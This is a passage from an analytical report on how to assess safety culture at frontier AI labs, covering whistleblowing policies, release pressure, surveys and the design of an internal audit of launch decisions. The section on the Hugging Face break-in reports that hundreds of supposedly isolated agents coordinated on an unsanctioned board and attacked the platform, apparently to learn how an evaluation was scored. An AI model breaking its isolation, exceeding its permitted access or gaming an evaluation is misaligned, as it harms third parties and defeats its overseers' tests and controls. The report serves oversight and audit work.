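Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. The institute cannot verify the answers. Most of the whistleblowing questions are about what a company's policy says, and a compliance department can answer those without knowing whether staff trust the policy.

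Refusing to answer also lowers a company's results, because the institute scored 29 features of each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 and gave zero wherever it had no information. The table compares the average scores with the two other measures for the five companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Culture score from Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade from the Future of Life Institute | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
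|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 20% | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 3% | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 58% | F | 1.0 |

The two studies had similar results for Anthropic but very different ones for xAI, which ranked second of 12 companies on culture in one and failed on governance in the other. Both results could be fair, since the studies are several months apart and cover different things. But a board member who saw only one study would get a very different impression of xAI from someone who saw only the other.

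Meta's policy scored nearly as well as the leaders', but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir about working there, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often retaliation follows.

Where the two studies agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. Some errors in SaferAI's work would therefore carry over to the institute's grades. The institute also concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

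### An anonymous survey of lab employees

The most direct way to learn what staff think is to ask them without going through their employers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to report risks, is trying this through a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to anyone who works at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension, and covers what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies handle concerns.

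The organizers have to confirm that respondents work at a lab without learning their identities. They rely partly on their recruitment methods, which they do not explain in detail. They also ask trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, look for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and remove contradictory answers. These checks would probably stop a casual impostor but not a former employee with a grudge.

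The checks also weaken the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection," but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. That metadata may be no more revealing than response times, but the employees whose answers matter most are likely to read the page carefully, and some may decide that taking the survey is too risky.

A larger problem is that respondents choose themselves. Suppose 20% of lab employees have a serious safety concern and 3% of them answer, compared with 1% of everyone else. About 43% of the respondents would then report a serious concern, more than double the true share. Fear could also bias the results the other way. A random sample would stop respondents from choosing themselves, but drawing one requires a full staff list, which only the companies have.

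AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. It does not intend to compare companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer. The results could therefore show which barriers lab employees often mention, but a board would learn little from them about its own company.

### From exit agreements to a published policy

Concerns among lab employees became public well before these studies. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that drew on interviews. One of the report's authors told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate." Staff, managers and models have changed a great deal since, so the report is poor evidence about the labs today.

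Two months later, the press reported that OpenAI was pressuring departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement and secrecy agreements. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and that the agreements would have barred even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks.

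OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy in January. It lets employees raise concerns with their manager, human resources, compliance or the legal department, or through an anonymous line that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published before the January announcement, criticized OpenAI for running reports through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute. OpenAI still lists the legal department among those that handle reports, and says only that certain issues "may" also go to the board's audit committee. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's policy full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but three out of ten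 on whether reports go to an impartial recipient.

The policy's other weakness is that it still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The rule is reasonable in itself, but the evidence that an unreleased model is dangerous may consist largely of confidential test results. An employee who wanted to warn a journalist would have to judge where the legal protection ends.

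### Release dates and safety tests

Competition gives labs a reason to release models quickly. An often-cited early example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, mentions reports that the model received less than a week of safety testing. The wiki's account is secondhand, and readers can learn little from the length of a test without knowing what the testers needed to do.

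Stelling and colleagues document two cases from 2025, using the companies' own texts as evidence. One week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of malicious insiders that the model's security had to withstand, without giving an adequate justification. This could be a sign of pressure to release on time, or Anthropic could have found the old wording impractical when it first had to apply it. In the other case, xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August left those limits out.

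The clearest cases from 2026 come from companies' own disclosures to outsiders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside experts finished their safety tests only after employees were widely using the model internally. It added that internal use is itself a risk once a model is very good at hacking, and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. OpenAI had also built a system to monitor its internal coding agents, AI models that carry out programming tasks on their own.

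Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last round of safety tests and the release, and had not mentioned them in its published summary. It replied that its full safety reports give more detail, and that it did not count 3.1 Pro as a new flagship model. Such changes are probably harmless in most cases, but a lab under pressure might call a larger change minor too, so an auditor would want to know who decides what counts as minor.

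Competition has also affected what labs promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, and published its reasons at length. According to the institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened such pledges, and some companies now make safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition influences the labs' policies, but weaker evidence about how their staff behave.

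The most direct evidence of release pressure would be an executive overruling a tester who had asked for more time, and none of these cases shows that. Testing can also fall short for ordinary reasons. METR, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but did not test it directly. OpenAI told the institute this was because METR had limited capacity and was already working on a longer-term assessment with the company.

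There is also evidence that labs sometimes hold back models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and later released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the best evidence of caution because the company made it before the government intervened and probably gave up revenue by doing so. The later restrictions are much weaker evidence about the labs' own cultures.

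Mythos's dangers were obvious and easy to demonstrate, so even a company in a hurry might have hesitated to release it. The decision to restrict it therefore does not rule out release pressure elsewhere. A lab's culture is tested harder when a model's safety results are ambiguous, its launch is two weeks away, and a rival's release is expected the same month.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that a model in internal testing at Anthropic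 had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

The attack shows why the timing of safety tests matters even for an unreleased model, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI was rushing.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). METR's findings cover what the agents did, but whether OpenAI should have foreseen it is for a court to decide.

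An assessment of OpenAI's culture would depend on what its staff knew before the attack. They may never have doubted that the agents were isolated. An engineer may have had doubts, and colleagues may have checked but missed the flaw. Or a manager may have heard the warning and gone ahead to stay on schedule. All three could have led to the same attack, but only the last would be clear evidence that pressure had overridden safety.

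The lawsuit could help resolve this, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. It could also end without an answer, as the cases against Wells Fargo's two auditors did when they settled.

### What public dissent reveals

On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 people, including senior researchers, had signed it by September. It also reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

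Public dissent could mean that lab employees feel free to speak, or that they tried to raise concerns internally without success. The letter is weak evidence for either view. Its signers asked the government to change policy and did not accuse their employers of ignoring a hazard. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had also both endorsed the option of slowing down if their rivals did the same. Signing the letter was therefore much safer than signing a petition against an employer's next release date would have been.

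A resignation is a bigger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that someone was seriously worried. But a person who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast might resign even from a lab that handles every internal complaint well.

Both explanations can be true of the same company. At Commonwealth Bank, many employees felt safe reporting problems but saw managers take too long to fix them. An investigator checking whether a lab has the same problem would need to know whether critics first raised their concerns internally, what answer they received, and what happened to their careers.

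Changes to non-disparagement agreements make it harder to compare levels of public criticism over time. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, two months after OpenAI promised not to enforce its own. Former employees can now speak with less fear of losing money, so public criticism could increase even if the labs have not become less safe.

Research on AI workers more generally suggests that some still fear speaking up. In interviews by a researcher at the University of Manchester, AI engineers described workplaces "where raising concerns costs you professionally." These engineers may not have worked at the leading labs, so the study is useful for deciding what to ask there but can't establish what the answers would be.

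### The people who never speak

Much of the testimony about labs comes from people who left and chose to talk. AIWI has collected six accounts from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. These can show what retaliation looks like and which arguments managers use, but not how common either is.

Suppose 200 people leave a lab in a year, and ten of them publicly say that it neglects safety. If the other 190 disagree, only 5% of those who left hold that view. If 90 of them agree but stay silent to protect their careers or equity, the figure is 50%. The public record would look the same in both cases. The people who stay may be less worried than those who left, since the most worried may already have gone.

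Testimony is much stronger evidence for a specific fact than for a general judgment. One departing employee's refusal to sign helped expose OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company's apology left little doubt about them. Anyone could read the terms, so no survey was needed to confirm them. Testimony is weaker evidence that a lab treats safety as an afterthought, because that claim concerns thousands of decisions, most of which no single witness saw. Praise from current employees calls for the same caution, since many of them own shares in their lab.

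## Designing a safety culture audit for an AI lab

An auditor inside an AI lab could check much of what outsiders have to infer, such as whether a tester asked for more time before a launch and what answer they got. A hypothetical lab has 2,000 employees. Sixty test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards, and another 300 work on products. The lab has launched eight major models in the past two and a half years. Its board asks the internal auditors whether safety findings change release decisions when a launch date is at stake.

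A verdict on the whole culture took Leeds Building Society a year, and a lab may release several models in that time. Asking only about release decisions is more practical, and those decisions leave dated records. However, this narrower audit would miss hazards that arise before any launch, as in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide what auditors at a lab could examine into models, the systems around them, and governance, which includes release gates and the power to override controls. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect their conclusions to last longest because governance structures seldom change. That last expectation seems optimistic for release rules, since Anthropic narrowed a security standard one week before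 a launch in 2025.

### Criteria from the EU code

The auditors need a standard that the lab did not create for the audit. The most useful public one is the European Union's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risk," meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models.

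The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers must do so another way. As of April 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to a safety culture audit. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

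Signatories to the *Code of Practice* promise in Measure 8.3 to "promote a healthy risk culture," and the measure lists seven example indicators. The table pairs each indicator with a test for the hypothetical lab.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Test at the lab | Result that would count against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Read leaders' messages from the two weeks before each launch | They mention the date and the competition but never the conditions for release |
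| Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Trace every recorded objection to its answer | Objections that nobody answered before the launch |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Review equity, bonuses, ratings and promotions | Product managers help to rate the people who test their models |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Survey all safety and product staff | Many cannot say what result would stop a launch |
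| Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | List problems found in test logs and see which ones reached a channel | Most never did |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Check the notices and ask staff where the policy is | Staff received the notice but cannot find the policy |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Follow the later pay and duties of anyone known to have done so | Losses that managers cannot explain |

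These are examples, and a signatory does not have to meet all seven. None has a threshold, so if 60% of staff feel comfortable, that could count as healthy or unhealthy. The seventh covers people who take information to the authorities. It may not cover a tester who objects in a meeting and then gets a poor rating, although that case is probably far more common.

None of the indicators mentions a launch date either, so the auditors have to look elsewhere in the code. Signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers are supposed to go ahead only when all of those risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, signatories must also describe to the EU's AI Office how they made the decision.

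The auditors can write two criteria from this. The first is that when a safety finding meets the lab's own written condition for holding a release, someone with authority either changes the release or records before the launch why no change is needed. The second is that the response does not depend on how close the launch is.

Measure 8.1 of the code also mentions internal audit. A lab counts as meeting that measure if, among other things, it makes someone such as a chief audit executive responsible for giving the board assurance on how it manages systemic risk, with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent." A lab can meet the measure in other ways, so the code encourages internal audit without requiring it.

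### Rebuilding the timeline of each launch

The auditors start with records, because most of them date from before anyone expected an audit. For each launch, they collect the test plan, the list of model versions, the test logs, messages between testers and managers, approved exceptions, the minutes of the release meeting, and the first document that mentions a launch date. One launch might look like this:

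| Days before launch | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The safety team plans 20 working days of tests on the final version | Test plan |
| 35 | The marketing team books the launch date | Calendar |
| 21 | Testers receive what they believe is the final version | Version list |
| 12 | A tester reports that the model exceeds the lab's limit for helping with cyberattacks, and asks for five more days | Team chat |
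| 9 | The training team delivers a new version | Version list |
| 6 | The head of safety agrees to repeat only two of nine tests | Exception form |
| 5 | The release meeting approves the launch, and the minutes show no dissent | Minutes |
| 4 | Journalists receive a confidential briefing | Email |

The version released to the public was only four days old when the people at the meeting approved it, and seven of the nine tests never covered it. A summary could still truthfully report three weeks of testing. The tester's objection was in the chat but not in the minutes.

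This still doesn't prove that the date overrode the finding. The new version may have fixed the problem, one of the two repeated tests may have confirmed the fix, and the tester may have withdrawn the request on a call. The auditors would need to see the repeated tests, ask the tester about the request, and find out who decided that the change was small enough to skip the other seven tests. The same question applies to Google DeepMind's "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

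The auditors should cover every model that ever had a planned launch date, including any the lab postponed or abandoned. If the lab cancelled two models because of safety findings, a review of only the eight that launched would leave out the best evidence in the lab's favor. The auditors should also record when each model became available to most employees, since the lab may have taken on the risk before the public launch. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls this date one of the most useful in a recent assessment of Anthropic by the evaluator METR.

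Once the auditors have all the timelines, they can compare early findings with late ones. Suppose testers made 40 serious findings, 25 of them more than two weeks before the planned launch and 15 closer to it. If 20 of the 25 early findings changed the release (80%), but only 5 of the 15 late ones did (33%), the timing probably affected whether a finding led to changes. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap, but the evidence is weaker if several findings come from the same launch and share a cause.

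Late findings might also be less serious, because testers run the most important tests first. Outside specialists can check this by grading the severity of all 40 findings without seeing the dates or what the lab did. If the late findings are as serious as the early ones, the innocent explanation becomes much weaker.

### What it means if no launch was delayed

Suppose the lab has delayed none of its eight launches for safety reasons. If a quarter of launches need a delay, a lab that delayed every launch that needed it would still have a 10% chance of delaying none in eight (0.75⁸). The record is suspicious but far from conclusive. The chance falls below 5% only after 11 launches without a delay.

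The probability that the lab is behaving well also depends on what the board believed beforehand, so it is not the same as the 10%. If the board thought the lab was equally likely to be one that delays launches when it should and one that never does, eight punctual launches would raise the probability that it never delays to about 91%.

Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that a quarter of launches deserve a delay. If only one in ten does, a careful lab would have a 43% chance of going eight launches without a delay, and the 91% would fall to 70%. An executive who thinks the lab is safe will prefer the one-in-ten rate. The lab can also respond to a finding without delaying the launch, by adding a safeguard, limiting access or removing a feature. A lab that tests early may seldom need to delay anything. The auditors should therefore count every change that a finding caused.

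The specialists who grade the findings can give a better figure than a guess. If they would have delayed two of the eight launches, the rate is a quarter. But then the auditors hardly need the calculation, because they can look at what happened before those two launches. The board would learn more from two cases in which the lab ignored a serious finding than from the absence of delays in eight launches.

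### Equity, bonuses and promotion

As in the Wells Fargo case, the auditors can predict what the rewards would lead people to do and then look for signs of that behavior. At a lab, equity may matter more than bonuses. A tester who holds $1 million in shares and expects a successful launch to raise their value by 5% would stand to gain $50,000. With the same rise, a product executive who holds $20 million in shares would gain $1 million.

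Most of that gain would remain after a two-week delay, so equity puts more pressure on people to avoid canceling a launch than to avoid postponing it. A delay matters more when the date itself is important, for instance because a rival is about to release a model or employees can sell shares the following month. The auditors should put share sales and funding rounds on the same timelines as the launches. Equity can also encourage caution, since a disaster could make the shares worthless, although people may discount an unlikely disaster more than a visible delay.

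Next, the auditors read the objectives of everyone who took part in a release decision. A product manager will reasonably have a launch date as an objective. If the head of testing has one too, nobody involved in the decision is rewarded for asking for more time.

Promotions show what the lab rewards in practice, but the numbers are small. Suppose 12 of the 60 safety staff recorded an objection to a launch, and two of them (17%) were promoted in the following year, compared with 16 of the other 48 (33%). Two more promotions among the objectors would close the gap, so it would not be enough to conclude that the lab penalizes dissent. It would justify reading the 12 files and comparing the reasons managers gave.

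### Surveying and interviewing safety and product staff

The survey goes to all 60 safety staff and all 300 product staff. If 40 of the safety staff answer, and 32 of them agree that a serious finding would hold up a launch, the lab could report a favorable result of 80%. But the true share among all 60 could be as low as 53% (32 of 60) if the 20 who did not answer would all have disagreed, or as high as 87% (52 of 60) if they would all have agreed.

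This range reflects the uncertainty from the 20 missing answers. It differs from a margin of error, which measures the uncertainty from random sampling, because the auditors asked everyone. The range assumes that people answered honestly. If five of the 32 gave a safe answer rather than an honest one, the bottom of the range falls to 45%.

This range is too wide to show whether the lab would meet a benchmark such as the Future of Life Institute's 70%. Getting more people to reply would help more than rewriting the questionnaire. If 80% of respondents were still favorable, about 53 of the 60 would have to answer for the worst case to reach 70%.

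Survey questions about general impressions provide especially weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In later informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Because surveys have problems with validity, the auditors should use their survey mainly to compare safety staff with product staff and to decide what to ask in interviews.

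The safety team is small enough to interview in full. At the length of the Leeds sessions, 60 interviews would take 60 to 90 hours. The auditors should add the product managers responsible for each launch and people who have left the safety team. They can ask everyone about the same events:

- "When did you first hear the date of the last launch you worked on, and from whom?"
- "What result would have stopped it, and who would have made that decision?"
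- "What did you want to test but did not?"
- "Tell me about a finding that changed a launch."

Disagreements between the two groups are useful because the timelines can often resolve them. If testers say that nothing ever stops a launch and product managers say that testers have stopped launches twice, the version lists and calendars should show who is right. If both groups agree but the records contradict them, the auditors have probably found something that people at the lab take for granted.

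### Observing a release meeting

The auditors also sit in on a release meeting. As with the board meetings that DNB observes, a good meeting proves little. If the lab records its meetings, the auditors should watch a few from before they announced the audit.

Auditors observing a launch meeting note whether anyone mentions the launch date before the test results, who asks about unfinished tests, and whether the minutes include the doubts people voiced. They also note how the chair asks for a decision. If the chair asks "Is there any reason not to launch?", a tester with doubts has to stop everyone else. Asking "Has the model met each condition?" instead requires those who want to launch to show that it has.

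Auditors may learn the most from what the company had already done when the meeting began. If it had briefed journalists and promised customers a date, the decision was largely made beforehand, and the auditors should find out where. In the example timeline, the briefing came a day after the meeting, which counts in the lab's favor.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Even if the lab's own auditors did all of this, they might not convince anyone outside the lab. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent outsiders verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and compare their practices with relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information." They want auditors to examine the whole organization, including how it makes safety decisions, because good tests of a model do little if the company disregards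 the results.

Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 was the best practice when they wrote in January 2026, and auditors at that level rely heavily on information from the company. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level see more internal information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out material deception only at Level 4.

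If the hypothetical lab chose which minutes and messages its auditors saw, the result would deserve little more confidence than the first level gives. It would deserve more if the auditors searched the systems themselves, though they could still miss agreements that executives made in person and didn't write down.

Brundage and colleagues place safety culture among the slower-moving subjects that need periodic deep reviews, with extra reviews after releases or serious incidents. This schedule would suit the lab, since a full audit takes up much of the time between launches. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about one major release every 110 days, so an 11-week engagement would fill 70% of that time. After one full engagement, the auditors could rebuild a single timeline after each launch, which might take a few days.

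Several contributors to the proposal are employed by organizations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from it. Its argument about companies checking their own work is still strong, given what Wells Fargo's auditors told the board.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest precedent for this kind of access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research and does not assess its culture, but it shows what a lab will let outsiders see and on what terms.

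METR's staff worked on their assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access at Anthropic "unprecedented." That access covered training metrics, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and time with relevant staff. METR also reviewed employee surveys and staffing data, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

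METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By METR's account, readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

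METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on both the public and private versions of that report, an approach that would transfer directly to an audit of release decisions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the company had passed that point. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Auditors at the hypothetical lab could likewise compare the test results that executives saw with the published summary, and look for doubts that the summary omits.

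Redactions might be a smaller problem in a culture audit. A rival would learn little from reading that a tester asked for five more days and got no answer. But the lab would have another motive to redact this, since a plaintiff could use it in court.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction but less far. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

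### Independence from the executives who set launch dates

The lab's auditors work for a company whose leaders want to launch, and the auditors may own shares in it. In theory they report to the board. But at a founder-led lab, the person who sets the launch date may also have great influence over the board. Gomez and colleagues note that earlier research raised this concern about founder-led companies.

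Some protections are easy to adopt. The board's safety committee can approve the audit's scope and set the audit head's pay without the chief executive's involvement. The lab can pay its auditors in cash. The Code of Practice already calls for larger signatories to separate the executive who monitors systemic risk from those who run research and products, and the same separation makes sense for auditors.

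A stronger approach is a co-sourced audit, in which an internal chief audit executive works with outside specialists. The insider knows where the records are, and the outsiders have less to lose by reporting unwelcome findings. In this engagement, the outsiders should lead the interviews and grade the findings, because a wish to please executives could do the most damage in those steps.

But outside auditors depend on the lab too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even an unpaid evaluator that meets this standard needs the company's permission to return. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and new ways of paying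 for audits. Until those exist, the audit contract could at least cover several years and let only the board's committee end it early.

### Technical competence

A manager may have had a good reason to ignore a finding. The test could have been faulty, or the model may have succeeded only with help that no real attacker would have. An auditor who cannot judge such an explanation has to accept it or seem unreasonable.

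The specialists can judge it, but they would still depend somewhat on the lab. Even METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, needed Anthropic's researchers to explain some of the numbers. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The specialists in this audit should therefore classify some findings as unclear instead of forcing each one into a category. If the lab resolves nearly every unclear finding in favor of launching on time, that pattern is worth reporting.

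The opposite gap is easier to overlook. Someone who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks may be a poor interviewer, so the audit team also needs someone with skills like those of DNB's psychologists.

### Access to messages and dissenters

The example timeline would look harmless without the tester's message. People write minutes and exception forms knowing that others will read them, so the auditors also need the team chats. The lab may object that searching the chats would invade employees' privacy, expose secrets and create evidence for lawsuits.

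The objection about secrets is the weakest. The auditors need dates, version numbers, test results and arguments about them, but not model weights or training methods. Gomez and colleagues list ways to protect sensitive material, such as tiered access, time limits, and "clean rooms" where auditors can read material but not take it away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR's staff company equipment and workspace, which also keeps sensitive material on the company's own systems.

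To protect privacy, the auditors can limit their search to work channels, the weeks before each launch, and messages about testing or launch dates. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable and harder to address. Lawyers might advise the lab to run the audit under legal privilege, which could keep the report out of court but also away from the public. Staff may also move sensitive conversations to the phone. The auditors can watch for suspicious patterns, such as a busy channel that goes quiet two weeks before every launch.

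If the lab can decline the auditors' requests, as Anthropic could, the auditors should give the board a list of every refusal and the reason for it. One refusal may mean nothing, but if the lab refuses to share any messages from the final week before three launches, the auditors should not give assurance on those launches.

Dissenters include people who have left the lab. The lab should release these people in writing from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from talking to the auditors. The auditors should find them through personnel records rather than through managers.

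### Anonymity in small teams

A lab may have only one person who tests models for a particular biological risk. If the report mentions a biology tester who objected to the fourth launch, everyone will know who it was. The 60 safety staff might work in ten teams of six, each too small to have its survey results reported separately under the Australian guide's minimum of about ten responses.

Results for a larger group can still reveal how people answered. If all ten people in a group say they fear retaliation, anyone who sees the result knows how each of them answered. If the lab publishes results for all 60 staff and for 55 of them, readers can subtract to get the results for the other five.

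The best approach is to base the findings on records and use interviews mainly to understand those records. A tester's message, for example, is in the chat whether or not the tester speaks to an auditor. The auditors should request the same records for every launch in the audit before the first interview, so that no request reveals what someone has just told them. An outside firm can hold the survey answers and interview notes and give the lab only combined results.

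This won't protect everyone, because some objections were never written down, and the auditors may be unable to report those without exposing the people who made them. The auditors should let each person decide whether to have their objection reported, and accept that the report will understate the amount of dissent if some decline.

### Agreed criteria

After the audit, executives could dispute almost any result by arguing that the finding was minor or that the framework allowed some judgment. The auditors should therefore agree on the pass criteria with the board before they see the data. For instance, they might require that at least nine in ten of the findings that met the lab's own conditions for holding a release got a written answer before the launch. They might also require that late findings changed releases about as often as early ones of equal severity. The nine-in-ten threshold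 is a judgment, but executives can't change it once the results are in.

Negotiation could make the criteria too soft. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves instead of confirming the company's choices. As a reasonable compromise, executives could comment on a draft in writing, while the safety committee and the outside specialists decide the final criteria. The report can include the comments so readers can see what the executives tried to change.

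The lab may also have changed its rules between launches. The auditors should judge each launch by the rules in force when its testing began, and separately list every change that made a rule easier to meet after results had come in. Otherwise, a lab could pass every time by loosening its rules.

### Power to make findings count

Commonwealth Bank's auditors issued three reports rated Red on money laundering controls, and the bank still responded too slowly. A lab's board could respond just as slowly to an audit report on release decisions, particularly if the next launch is a month away.

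The board can adopt a rule in advance that the lab will not launch a model while a finding that meets the rule's conditions for a hold has no written answer. An executive could override the rule only by signing an explanation and sending it to the safety committee before the launch. If the auditors could veto launches themselves, they would be auditing their own decisions. In the example timeline, the rule would have required someone to explain in writing why seven tests were unnecessary, which takes an hour if the reason is good.

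The auditors can then check the next two launches. If executives override the rule both times with nearly identical explanations, the rule has become a formality.

The board may be under the same pressure as the executives, for example because its investors want revenue. In that case, better internal auditing will not help much, and someone outside the company needs to read the findings. In the EU, that could be the AI Office. Under Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice*, a signatory gives the office its report on a model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The report has to describe how the company decided to proceed, so the auditors can compare that description with their timeline. Executives who would tolerate a critical audit report may be much less willing to give a regulator an account that their own auditors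 have shown to be wrong.

The lab could also let the co-sourced specialists publish a summary on terms like METR's, which would let them disclose what the lab removed and whether the conclusion depends on it. The summary might report, for example, that late findings changed releases less than half as often as early ones, without naming a model or a tester. The lab's leaders would have to agree to these terms before anyone knew the findings, and a refusal would also be evidence about the lab's safety culture.
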